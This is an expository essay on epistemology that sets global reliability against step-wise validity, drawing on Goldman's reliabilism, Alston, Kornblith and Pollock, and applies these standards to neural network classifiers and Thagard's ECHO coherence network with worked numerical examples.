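# Global reliability and step-by-step validity in judging neural networks

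## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone who knows the rules of a mathematical proof can check it line by line and find the first mistake, because every line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a stated rule. An image classifier, a program that labels photographs as "dog" or "bus", for example, has no such lines to check. Suppose its developers test it on many photographs and find that 95% of the labels are right. They cannot tell from this figure whether the program reached any particular label in a good way, or whether "a good way" means anything here beyond reaching the right label.

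The proof and the classifier illustrate two standards for judging a reasoner: how often it is right overall, and whether each of its inferences is good. For systems of explicit rules, logicians first establish that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. They then judge a single inference by whether one of those rules licenses it. In this report, the "classical order of evaluation" means assessing a system's overall reliability and structure first, then judging its single inferences by its rules. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a similar pattern. Philosophers known as reliabilists ask how often a way of forming beliefs leads to true ones, and they judge a single belief by how the believer came to hold it.

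The order may only partly fit the classifier. Many image classifiers are neural networks, whose knowledge is spread across many numerical connection strengths. The first stage seems to carry over, since developers can measure how often a network is right. The second stage requires individual inferences and rules for judging them, and a network may contain neither. If so, assessors must either stop after the first stage or find something else to examine.

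### Validity and soundness

An inference step is a transition from identifiable premises to an identifiable conclusion, and an assessor can judge it separately from other steps. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can have false premises, as in "All fish are mammals; trout are fish; so trout are mammals." A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

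Logicians also apply the word "sound" to whole systems. A system is sound when every conclusion that its rules allow someone to derive from a set of premises follows validly from those premises. In the classical order, logicians prove this kind of soundness in the first stage. They can then check each line of a proof by comparing it with the rules, without thinking further about truth.

A piece of reasoning has step-wise validity when a good rule permits every step. This requires more than a valid connection between the first premises and the last conclusion. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (1979) imagines a man named Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of hopelessly muddled reasoning. A mathematical truth cannot be false, so no argument for it can have true premises and a false conclusion. Nelson's argument is therefore valid by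 the definition above, whatever its premises are. But his steps are bad, and Goldman concludes that his belief is not justified, even though it is guaranteed to be true.

### Process reliabilism

Nelson's belief lacks justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* explains justification as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge. It also reports that most philosophers now accept that a justified belief can be false. For example, a physicist of the late 1700s had good reason to accept Newton's mechanics, although Einstein later showed that it was not quite right.

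Goldman set out to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which already contain the idea of justification. He compared ways of forming beliefs and observed that those people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often lead to error, while those people regard as good, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, lead mostly to truth. His proposal, process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

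Reliability in this sense is a truth ratio, the number of true outputs divided by the number of all outputs. Goldman does not say how high the ratio must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold below 1.0 and presumably well above 0.5, but otherwise leaves it as vague as the ordinary idea of justification. Only a type of process can have such a ratio. Looking at birds in good light may lead to true beliefs 80 per cent of the time, whereas a single look either leads to a true belief or does not.

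Goldman uses "process" to mean any operation that maps inputs to outputs, so his theory is easy to extend to a classifier, which maps photographs to labels. But Goldman's outputs are beliefs, and he counts only operations inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. Applying the theory to a classifier therefore means either treating its labels as if they were beliefs or asking about the beliefs of a person who relies on them.

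Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so Goldman uses a separate standard for reasoning. He calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Under the two main clauses of his theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs, such as perception. A belief based on other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process that led from them is at least conditionally reliable. This structure resembles a proof, with perception supplying the axioms and conditionally reliable processes serving as the rules. Reliabilism therefore allows us to judge reasoning step by step when it is made up of steps.

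Conditional reliability is the closest thing in Goldman's theory to validity, but it is much weaker, especially over long chains of reasoning. A valid step with true premises always has a true conclusion, so a chain of valid steps preserves truth however long it is. But if each step goes right 95 per cent of the time when its inputs are true, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all the steps in a chain of twenty go right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. Goldman concedes in a note that a series of fairly reliable processes may be extremely unreliable, and that his clauses would still count the final belief as justified. He replies that he wants to capture the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a more demanding theory could strengthen the clauses. This reply offers little help to anyone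 who wants to rely on a long chain of reasoning.

### Global and local reliability

A truth ratio depends on which cases go into it. In Goldman's example, Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards away than if he caught a glimpse at a great distance, because eyesight is wrong more often at a distance. A single truth ratio for eyesight in general would hide this difference.

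The same can happen to the classifier. If it correctly labels 882 of 900 daytime photographs and 68 of 100 night ones, it is right on 950 of 1,000, the 95 per cent of the opening example. Its accuracy is 98 per cent on the daytime photographs and 68 per cent on the night ones.

Global reliability is the share of a process's outputs that are true over its whole range of uses, and local reliability is the share over a restricted range, such as inputs similar to the present one. The 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism similarly distinguishes the reliability of a type of process across all or many of its applications from getting the truth in situations linked to the one at hand. It notes that Goldman's later book *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) uses both in its account of knowledge.

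Authors use "global" in different senses. Some count only the uses that a process has in the actual world. Others count every input it could receive, which for an image classifier includes pictures of pure static. Still others consider how the process would perform across many possible environments. A classifier can be reliable in the first sense but not in the second. Goldman leaves open whether a "tendency" to produce true beliefs is an actual long-run frequency or also covers what would happen in cases that never occur. He thinks people seldom separate the two because they expect them to be roughly equal.

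### How a neural network computes an output

A connectionist system, or neural network, consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a model in which many simple units excite or inhibit one another through connections whose strength can change. The term "connectionist" belongs to cognitive science, but it also covers current technology. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism has a section on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which it describes as the movement's new wave.

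The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a basic neural network as having input units, output units and hidden units between them. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. In an image classifier, an input unit's activation may be the brightness of one pixel, and each output unit may correspond to one label. Each connection between units has a weight, also a number, which is positive if the sending unit excites the receiving unit and negative if the sending unit inhibits it.

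To find the activation of a hidden unit, the program multiplies the activation of each sending unit by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns any sum below a threshold into zero. With activations a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and the function f, the result is f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ). Suppose three input units have the activations 1, 0 and 0.5, and their connections to one hidden unit have the weights 0.8, −0.4 and −0.6. The products are 0.8, 0 and −0.3, which add up to 0.5. If the threshold is 0.2, the hidden unit's activation is 0.5. The program repeats this for every hidden unit, layer by layer, until it has the activations of the output units. The label of the output unit with the highest activation can serve as the answer.

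All the units apply much the same function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. The network learns these from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. In backpropagation, the most widely used method of supervised training, the weights start at random values. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After many rounds, the network may give the right outputs for both the training examples and new ones. It can learn to recognize pictures of dogs without anyone telling it which features define a dog, and its individual weights may have no meaning that a person could state.

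Developers then estimate how reliable the finished network is. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a classifier's accuracy as the probability that its label is correct for a case drawn at random from a given source. Developers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a track record, the proportion of correct outputs in a sample. They take the sample from a test set kept out of training, because a network's track record on its training examples tends to overstate its accuracy. The "95 in 100" of the opening example is a track record, which gives evidence of the classifier's reliability.

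Networks also differ in how their units represent things. In a localist representation, one unit stands for one item, such as a word or a proposition. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this scheme "local" in *Distributed Representations* and regard it as the most straightforward. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activation over many units stands for one item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

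### The order of explanation and the order of inquiry

Reliability can come "first" in two senses. It comes first in the order of explanation if it is the fact that makes another fact hold, and first in the order of inquiry if it is what an assessor finds out first. A thermometer's accuracy comes first in the order of explanation, because it explains why someone can trust this morning's reading. But people find out that the thermometer is accurate from single readings, by holding it in melting ice or comparing it with another instrument, so the readings come first in the order of inquiry. One reading is seldom enough to establish accuracy, since even a broken clock that shows three o'clock is right if someone looks at it at three.

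According to Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. For example, a person may have learned something from excellent evidence and long since forgotten the evidence. Goldman regards the belief as still justified, even if the person cannot give a justification when asked.

Critics think this standard counts too many beliefs as justified. In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think either that he has it or that he lacks it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour concludes that the belief is not justified, although a reliable process produced it.

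One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Goldman's 1992 work, explains how people judge whether a belief is justified. They first form opinions about the track records of various processes and sort the processes into mental lists of good and bad ones. They then judge a single belief by which list its process is on, and clairvoyance, or something like it, is on the bad list. This is a reliabilist form of the classical order, in which people assess the track record before the single belief. But the reply is a theory of how people attribute justification, and it would not follow that justification itself depends on anyone's list.

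The developers of the classifier also begin with single cases. They compare the network's label for each photograph in the test set with the correct one and count the matches. This checks whether each output is true. It doesn't require them to judge an inference, or even to know whether the network makes any, so they get their figure without having reached the second stage of the classical order. A logician, by contrast, can often establish a system's reliability without sampling its outputs, by showing that each of its few rules preserves truth and that every derivation, however long, uses only those rules.

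## How a system of explicit rules is judged before its single inferences

A logical calculus is a fixed list of rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A very small one might have three rules, in which A and B stand for any sentences. The first lets us infer "A" from "A and B". The second lets us infer "A or B" from "A". The third, which logicians call modus ponens, lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

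### Soundness and the checking of a proof

Logicians first check whether each rule preserves truth, meaning that it never leads from true sentences to a false one. They do this by going through the possible combinations of true and false. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, so A is true whenever "A and B" is. "A or B" is true when at least one part is, so it is true whenever A is. Logicians count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so if A and "if A then B" are both true, B must be true. A rule for inferring A from "A or B" would fail, because A may be false while B is true.

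The soundness theorem extends this result from single rules to proofs of any length. Suppose all the premises of a proof are true but some line is false. The first false line isn't a premise, so it must come by one of the rules from earlier lines, which are all true. But the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so no line of the proof can be false.

Here is a three-line proof in the small calculus:

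1. The lamp is on and the door is open. (premise)
2. The lamp is on. (from line 1, by the rule for "and")
3. The lamp is on or the window is broken. (from line 2, by the rule for "or")

A reader can check the derivation by comparing only the forms of its sentences, without knowing anything about the lamp, the door or the window. Line 2 repeats the first half of line 1, and line 3 joins line 2 to another sentence with "or". If line 1 is true, the soundness theorem guarantees that line 3 is true.

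This check differs from a check for truth. If someone replaced line 3 with "The window is broken", the new line might well be true, but the reader would reject it because no rule leads to it. The check is also stricter than a test of validity. A two-line proof that jumped from line 1 to line 3 would be a valid argument, but the reader would ask for the missing line because no single rule covers the jump. The check consists of comparing shapes, so a computer can do it, even for a proof that a neural network wrote.

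### From valid arguments to justified beliefs

It is tempting to judge people's beliefs in the same way. Kornblith, in *What Does Logic Have to Do with Justified Belief?*, describes a view that he calls the Arguments-On-Paper Thesis. List everything a person believes, and mark the propositions that need no argument. Another proposition on the list is justified for that person if a good argument leads to it from the marked ones. The person's belief in it is justified if, in addition, they hold it because of that argument. (Some versions mark every proposition on the list.)

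Kornblith thinks the phrase "rule of inference" makes this view seem less questionable than it is. A rule of a calculus relates sentences, whereas an inference is an event in someone's mind. A good argument for a belief may exist on paper and have nothing to do with why the person holds it.

Nelson's muddled mathematics was one example of this gap, and Goldman gives others. Suppose a woman justifiably believes q, and q entails p, but she believes p for an unrelated reason. Her belief in p may then be unjustified. This is so even if she justifiably believes that q entails p, since she may never have used those two beliefs to infer p.

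In another of Goldman's examples, Humperdink studies logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "or" sentence with at least 40 different parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a sentence, whose seventh part is "I exist". The sentence follows from "I exist", and it cannot be false if Humperdink believes it. But he doesn't notice this and accepts the sentence because of Fraud's rule, so Goldman concludes that his belief is unjustified. A reader who saw only "I exist" and the long sentence would find nothing wrong with the inference from one to the other.

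Kornblith argues that a justified belief doesn't need an argument of this kind either. A deductive argument leads from truths to truths in every logically possible environment, but much human inference, on his account, works only because the world has certain regularities. People who see one piece of copper conduct electricity conclude that all copper does, but they don't conclude from one penny that all the coins in a pocket are pennies. They generalize from tiny samples mainly where nature is uniform. A creature born with a tendency to infer fire from smoke would likewise be very reliable, even without evidence that the two go together.

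Defenders of the Arguments-On-Paper Thesis can point out that people ask one another for reasons and often give up beliefs they cannot defend. They can also cite the psychologist Lance Rips, who argues that people without training in logic regularly make valid deductions. Kornblith accepts that people have some logical abilities, but he thinks that when they look back on how they formed a belief, they often construct a suitable argument and mistake it for the cause.

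His case does not change how written proofs are checked, since a proof is good or bad whatever went on in its writer's mind, but it limits what such a check can establish about the writer. It also means that how we assess many inferences depends on where they take place. A reader can check the lamp proof without knowing anything about the world, but assessing the inference from smoke to fire requires knowing how often smoke comes from fire in the creature's surroundings.

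### Goldman's rules of justification

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman kept the two stages of the logician's procedure but changed the tests. Rabinowitz (2005) sets out the book's two main principles in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*. A belief is justified if and only if a right system of justification rules permits it. A system is right if and only if it permits certain basic psychological processes and using these processes would yield a high enough proportion of true beliefs, which must be above one half.

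The proportion of true beliefs matters because their number alone is a poor guide. Someone who believed every proposition and its negation would have an enormous number of true beliefs, but exactly half of their beliefs would be true, not more than half.

Goldman did not simply take his rules from logic. According to Rabinowitz, he thought that deductive logic covers only part of the reasoning people need, and that attempts at a logic for the rest were too problematic to fill the gap. Formal logic also contains nothing about psychological states, whereas a justification rule is about moving from one such state to another. He also denied that a system is right because a community accepts it or because it produces beliefs that fit together, since communities have been wrong about many things and a deluded person's beliefs may fit together perfectly.

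Alston points out in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* that reliability enters Goldman's theory as a constraint on systems of rules, not as an account of what justification is. A system is right because the processes it permits are reliable, and a single belief is justified because the system permits it.

Goldman began with rules about transitions between mental states. Under one such rule, a person who believes q, r and s may come to believe p if the three together imply p. But someone might believe all three premises and accept p on a hunch, without seeing that it follows, and the rule would still permit that belief. Goldman therefore decided that the rules should permit processes, meaning particular kinds of causal chain, instead of transitions between states.

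Alston complains that Goldman never describes a permissible process, and he suggests looking only at how a mechanism maps inputs to outputs. A modus ponens mechanism takes the beliefs "if p then q" and "p" and produces the belief "q". A hunch mechanism takes any set of beliefs and produces whatever the person has a hunch about. The modus ponens mechanism regularly turns true beliefs into true beliefs, but there is no reason to expect the hunch mechanism to do the same. Alston thinks this level of description is enough for an epistemologist, who can leave the mechanism's inner workings to psychologists.

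This makes assessment simpler, but a single case may not show which mechanism produced the conclusion. A person with a hunch and a person using modus ponens may reach the same conclusion from the same premises. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to see what they conclude from other premises or examine their reasoning process directly.

Alston agrees with most of Goldman's theory but objects to some of its details, including the word "permit". People usually cannot choose what to believe, so permitting someone to hold a belief makes as little sense as permitting them to have a certain blood pressure. Alston replaces the permissions with principles for evaluating beliefs and leaves the rest of the theory unchanged.

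Alston also objects to using one minimum truth ratio for every process. Even careful judgments about other people's motives are wrong more often than judgments about things in plain view. Yet a woman who has carefully considered the alternatives may be justified in believing that a colleague's main aim is to run the company. Alston would set the standard for each kind of process by what people can realistically expect of it, which would turn the first stage into many separate assessments.

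Alston and Goldman also disagree about which cases go into the ratio. They agree that the actual track record cannot settle the matter, since an instrument nobody has used may still be reliable. Goldman's 1986 book counts what would happen in "normal worlds", possible worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual one. Alston imagines a world in which a deity makes beliefs based on spontaneous fantasy generally come true. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to call the inhabitants unjustified because fantasy is unreliable in worlds like ours. By 1988 Goldman had changed his view and counted worlds close to the believer's own.

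The philosopher Roderick Firth questioned how anyone could carry out the first stage. To find out which rules lead to true beliefs, an assessor must already be able to recognize true beliefs, and that takes rules. Rabinowitz reports Goldman's reply that this circularity affects every criterion, since people must use their own mental processes to pick out any system of rules. Logicians similarly use modus ponens to prove that modus ponens preserves truth. Goldman's reply shows that reliability is no worse than rival criteria in this respect, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

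### Steps that are only probable

The classical order can work even if nobody can prove that a rule is sound. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, discuss statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that have typically been more reliable than human experts on a wide variety of problems. Researchers can establish such a formula's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened. Anyone can then check a single prediction by repeating the calculation, although a correct calculation may still give a false prediction.

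In his 1979 paper, Goldman requires only that reasoning in general be conditionally reliable, which is a weaker standard than truth preservation. He applies the same standard to memory, because memory cannot be expected to turn a false belief into a true one.

A good inference is not enough to justify a belief. Goldman considers a man who reasons very well from a set of beliefs, some of which are unjustified. Goldman admits that it is tempting to call him justified, since he did as well as anyone could from that starting point. But knowledge requires the belief to have at least one line of ancestry in which every process was reliable or conditionally reliable.

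Errors add up even when each step is more reliable than in the earlier twenty-step example, where each succeeded 95 per cent of the time. If each of fifty steps succeeds with probability 0.99, and failures are independent, all fifty succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For this to reach 0.95, each step would have to succeed with probability of about 0.999.

These figures assume that steps fail independently. If no two steps ever failed in the same chain, the probability of at least one failure would be 50 × 0.01, or 0.5, and half of all chains would be free of failures. If the failures always came together, perhaps because a single misunderstanding ruins every step, the probability of a chain without failures would be 0.99. So an assessor who knows only that each step is 99 per cent reliable can conclude only that the probability of every step succeeding is between 0.5 and 0.99.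 The conclusion is true somewhat more often than that if a chain with a failed step sometimes reaches a true conclusion by luck.

### What the second stage requires

Judging single inferences by the rules of a system works under three conditions:

1. An assessor can identify the steps, including the premises and conclusion of each.
2. Each step is an instance of a rule that someone has assessed at the first stage.
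3. The merits of the steps combine in a known way into the merit of the whole.

The lamp proof meets all the conditions. Its lines are numbered, each inference fits a rule that preserves truth, and a chain of truth-preserving steps preserves truth. The man with the hunch fails the first condition because, although his premises and conclusion are easy to list, he made no inference that connects them. Humperdink applied Fraud's rule, which would not pass a first-stage test. The fifty probable steps may all be identifiable instances of well-tested rules, but nobody can calculate the reliability of the chain without knowing how the steps' failures are related.

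A mental process may also be hard to assess at the first stage in a way that holds from one person to another. Modus ponens preserves truth whatever sentences people apply it to. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, doubts that the basic processes of the mind are like this. Suppose people who acquire a new belief search their memories for information that fits it. The search will tend to lead them to further truths if most of their stored beliefs are true, and into error if most are false. Hatfield concludes that the search has no reliability independent of those beliefs.

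Conditional reliability deals with part of this problem. An assessor can treat the stored beliefs as inputs and ask how often the search leads to truths when those beliefs are true. But Hatfield raises a similar problem about concepts. People must learn the concept of a chair before they can detect chairs reliably. Goldman could respond by assessing the processes through which people learn concepts. Hatfield answers that these processes do not constrain the truth of what people learn. He compares a human learner to a general-purpose computer, whose reliability depends on its program. If he is right, assessors must test the process together with what a particular person has learned, and they cannot assume the result holds for someone from another culture.

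### Whether reliability can guide a reasoner

The philosopher John Pollock objects to using reliability as a standard for reasoning because he holds that norms of reasoning must be able to direct a thinker. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, he points out that people can respond to their beliefs about whether a process is reliable, but not to whether it actually is. A norm of using whatever processes are actually reliable therefore cannot direct their thinking. Pollock concludes that reliabilism must be a theory of something else, presumably knowledge.

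One reply is that a standard of justification may have a purpose other than advising people what to believe. Goldman, in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, calls the advisory view the regulative conception and considers another conception equally tenable. An assessor can use a standard that the person being assessed could not follow, just as a doctor can judge a patient's blood pressure by a standard the patient cannot meet at will.

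The two-stage structure suggests a further reply to Pollock's argument. A woman who reasons by modus ponens responds to the form of her beliefs, which she can access. She doesn't have to respond to the reliability of modus ponens, because reliability only determines whether the rule belongs in a right system. The argument therefore counts against a rule that mentions reliability, but not obviously against choosing other rules because they are reliable.

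The objection still has some force when people must decide which rules to adopt, because they can rely only on their beliefs about reliability, which may be wrong. Philosophers also disagree about what guidance would require. Goldman has argued that even if justification is supposed to guide belief, it need not depend only on what the believer has access to, and *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification* claims to refute his argument. The dispute matters less for someone judging a system from outside. Developers can use reliability to decide whether to trust a classifier, even though the classifier cannot use it to choose a label.

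Pollock doesn't expect all thinking to follow norms of this kind. He separates step-by-step reasoning, which he believes people can observe by introspection, from what he calls "quick and inflexible" modules. One such module estimates the path of a baseball in time for a person to catch it. People are aware of the estimate but not of how they made it, so Pollock holds that rational norms don't apply to the module's workings. People normally accept such outputs, but use reasoning to override them when they have grounds for doubt, for instance if the ball is about to hit a telephone pole.

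## Networks whose units stand for propositions

The hidden units of most neural networks are hard to interpret, just as people cannot observe how they estimate a baseball's path. Some connectionist systems, however, use a localist representation, in which each unit stands for one proposition. An assessor can name every unit in such a network and follow its activation over time. If single inferences can be found and judged in any neural network, they should be easiest to find in these networks.

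### Acceptance as a competition

In a winner-take-all network, rival units inhibit one another until only one remains active. Suppose one unit stands for "The butler did it" and another for "The gardener did it", and they start with activations of 0.6 and 0.5. At each update, the program reduces each unit's activation by half of the other unit's activation and replaces any negative result with zero. The activations become 0.35 and 0.20, then 0.25 and 0.025, then about 0.24 and 0. After that the activations stop changing, and only the butler unit remains active.

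In chapter 15 of *Epistemology and Cognition*, on acceptance and uncertainty, Goldman discusses how such networks might explain the way people accept and reject beliefs. Evidence supports propositions to different degrees, but people often simply accept one and reject its rivals. Explaining this with a winner-take-all network is attractive because it turns differences of degree into a single choice.

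It makes that choice even when the evidence is poor. If the two units start at 0.06 and 0.05, every later figure is a tenth of what it was, and the butler's unit still wins. Suppose a network must repeatedly choose among three suspects whose chances of guilt are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Its best strategy is to always pick the most likely suspect, but it will then be right only 40 per cent of the time, which falls short of the truth ratio of more than one half that Goldman's 1986 theory requires. To do better, the network would need a way to leave some questions open.

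In *Connectionism and epistemology*, Thagard (1989) answers some of Goldman's questions about how to evaluate connectionist programs. His main tool is ECHO, a program he presented in *Explanatory coherence* (1989). In ECHO, rival propositions inhibit one another, but links between propositions that support one another allow a whole group to be accepted together.

### How ECHO works

Thagard introduces the idea with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence* (Mills and Gutierrez, 2016) explains that someone who sees corner A as part of the front face must also see corners B, C and D as part of it. In a network, the unit for "A is in front" would therefore excite the units for "B is in front", "C is in front" and "D is in front".

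ECHO treats scientific theories in a similar way. Its programmer lists some hypotheses and pieces of evidence, and states which hypotheses explain which evidence and which propositions contradict each other. The program then builds a network according to Thagard's principles of explanatory coherence:

- Each proposition gets one unit.
- If a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence or another hypothesis, an excitatory link joins their units. If several hypotheses explain something together, excitatory links also join them to one another, and the more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker its links are. This favours simple explanations.
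- If two propositions contradict each other, an inhibitory link joins their units.
- A special unit, whose activation always stays at 1, excites every evidence unit. This gives the results of observation some acceptability of their own.

The links are symmetric. A hypothesis excites the evidence it explains, and the evidence excites the hypothesis.

The program then updates the activations, which can range from −1 to 1. For each unit, it first finds the weighted sum of the linked units' activations, as other neural networks do. This sum is the unit's net input, or "net" for short. The program then combines it with the unit's own present activation, a. A small number d, the decay, pulls the activation towards zero when nothing sustains it:

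- If net is positive, the new activation is a(1 − d) + net(1 − a).
- If net is negative, the new activation is a(1 − d) + net(a + 1).

The factors (1 − a) and (a + 1) make the changes smaller as a unit approaches 1 or −1. The program repeatedly updates all the units together until the activations stop changing, at which point the network has settled. According to a commentary on Guarini's *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, units with positive activation represent accepted propositions, and those with negative activation represent rejected ones. The commentary also notes that a network may never settle, and that evidence units can end up inactive despite the help of the special unit. ECHO can therefore reject an observation that fits badly with everything else.

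### Two rival hypotheses

Suppose hypothesis H1 explains two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, while its rival H2 explains only E1. For easy arithmetic, let every excitatory link have a weight of 0.1, let the inhibitory link between H1 and H2 have a weight of −0.2, and let the decay be 0.05. All units except the special one start at zero.

At the first update, only the evidence units receive any input. Each gets 0.1 × 1 from the special unit and rises to 0.1. At the second update, H1 receives 0.1 × 0.1 from each evidence unit and rises to 0.02, while H2 receives input from E1 alone and rises to 0.01. At the third update, H1 and H2 begin to inhibit each other. H1's net input is 0.1 × 0.185 + 0.1 × 0.185 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.035, so its new activation is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.035 × 0.98, or about 0.053.

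| Update | E1 | E2 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.326 | 0.324 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Settled | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 | −0.67 |

H2 rises until the seventh update, when it reaches about 0.06. It then falls because H1 has become active enough for its inhibition of H2 to outweigh the support from E1. H2 drops below zero at the twelfth update. Its negative activation, multiplied by the negative weight between the two units, then gives H1 a positive input.

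E1 ends up less active than E2, even though two hypotheses explain E1 and only one explains E2. This happens because E1 still has an excitatory link to H2, whose negative activation now pulls it down. The result is odd if we read the final activations as degrees of support, because an observation doesn't usually become more doubtful when we discover that a failed theory also explains it.

### Oxygen against phlogiston

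Thagard applied ECHO to several real arguments, including Darwin's case for evolution, the reasoning in legal trials, and a dispute in chemistry between two theories of burning. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston, but Antoine Lavoisier argued that the body takes up oxygen from the air.

Thagard's input for this case contains eight pieces of evidence, six oxygen hypotheses and six phlogiston hypotheses. The oxygen hypotheses explain seven of the eight pieces, including the observation that a burned body gains exactly as much weight as the air it absorbs. The phlogiston hypotheses explain three: that burning gives off heat and light, that metals turn to a powdery residue when heated in air, and that one burning body can set fire to another. Only two pairs of hypotheses contradict each other directly, one about what happens when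 a body burns and the other about what happens when a metal turns to residue.

The oxygen hypotheses win, even though they do not explain one observation, the spread of fire from body to body. Inhibition reaches most of the phlogiston hypotheses only indirectly, through the two that have direct rivals, so the phlogiston hypotheses are rejected as a group. A theory can win without explaining everything, as long as it fits better overall than its competitor.

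The result matches what chemists later concluded, but the input came from Lavoisier's side of the dispute. A defender of phlogiston would have listed different evidence and claimed more explanations for the phlogiston theory. The example therefore shows that ECHO can reproduce the outcome of Lavoisier's argument as he saw it. It is much weaker evidence that ECHO would have picked the right theory from a neutral description of the chemistry of the time.

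### Why an update is not an inference

An assessor can inspect every part of the small example. Every unit has a stated meaning, every weight is known, and anyone with a calculator can check every update. Each update may seem to be an inference, because the program follows an explicit rule. At the third update, for example, it uses that rule to compute a new activation of H1 from the activations of E1, E2 and H2.

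But the activations represent conclusions only once the network has settled. H1 and H2 are both positive from the second update through the eleventh. If positive activation meant acceptance at every update, the network would accept two contradictory hypotheses ten times in a row before rejecting one of them.

Units in ECHO can also support each other. E1 raises the activation of H1, and at the next update H1 raises the activation of E1. This is by design, because ECHO is meant to find a set of propositions that fit together. In a proof, it would be a mistake for a line to depend on a later one, because the conclusion would be among its own premises.

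One could still treat the updates as steps in a calculation, like the arithmetic in a statistical prediction rule, and check whether the program carried out each step correctly. This check can reveal a programming error, but it cannot show that accepting H1 was justified. For that, an assessor would have to ask whether repeating the formula until the network settles tends to favour true propositions, a tendency that no single update has by itself.

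So it is natural to evaluate the settled state and the procedure that reaches it. Thagard describes hypothesis evaluation as a constraint satisfaction problem in which each link is a constraint. Two propositions joined by an excitatory link should be accepted or rejected together, and two joined by an inhibitory link should not both be accepted. Usually no state can satisfy every constraint, so the best state satisfies as many as possible, with heavier links counting for more.

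A simple measure of this fit is the sum, over all links, of each link's weight times the activations at its two ends. For the settled state in the example, the sum is about 0.34. If H1 and H2 swapped activations and the evidence units stayed the same, it would be about 0.22. The difference comes from E2, which fits with H1 winning but not with H1 losing. The comparison is between whole states, so it does not require knowing the order of the updates.

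Researchers have used related measures to prove properties of networks in advance. *Energy and The Behavior of Connectionist Models*, a technical report that covers winner-take-all networks, calls it exceedingly difficult to establish that a connectionist model behaves correctly. For a restricted class of models, though, researchers can prove some properties by defining a quantity similar to energy in physics. For example, if every update lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, the network cannot cycle forever through states of different energy.

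Such a proof resembles the first stage of the classical order because it covers every run of the network at once. But a result about energy connects the update rule with a kind of internal fit, whereas the soundness theorem connects the rules of a calculus with truth.

Even consistency depends on the numbers the programmer chooses. If the inhibitory weight in the example is −0.05 instead of −0.2, H1 settles at about 0.73 and H2 at about 0.47. Both values are positive, so the network accepts H1 and H2 even though they contradict each other and no sound calculus could derive both from true premises.

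Ties are also sensitive to the starting activations. Removing E2 and restoring the weight of −0.2 makes H1 and H2 equally well supported. If they start at the same activation, both settle at about 0.28. If H1 starts even slightly higher, it ends at about 0.80 and H2 at about −0.64. The final activations then make H1 look far better supported than H2, although the evidence favours neither.

Accepting only highly active propositions avoids some of these problems. Schank and Ranney do this when they compare ECHO's evaluations with those of human subjects. With a minimum activation of 0.5, the network with weak inhibition accepts only H1, and the exact tie leads to no acceptance. This lets ECHO leave a question open, which a simple winner-take-all network can't do. It doesn't help when a small head start breaks the tie, because H1's final activation of 0.80 is well above the minimum. An assessor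 can detect that problem only by running the network again from other starting values.

### Whether a coherent state is likely to be true

None of these checks shows that the accepted propositions are true. If E1 and E2 came from a detective novel, the network would settle in the same state. The accepted propositions would then be like the beliefs of Goldman's deluded person, which fit together perfectly.

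ECHO partly answers this with its special unit, which favours propositions that describe observations. According to Mills and Gutierrez, Thagard gives these propositions priority because the methods behind them have led to true beliefs. The network's connection with truth therefore comes from outside, since someone has to establish that telescopes, balances or witnesses are reliable before connecting their reports to the special unit. The reliability of the methods of observation still comes first, and the network's own contribution remains to be assessed.

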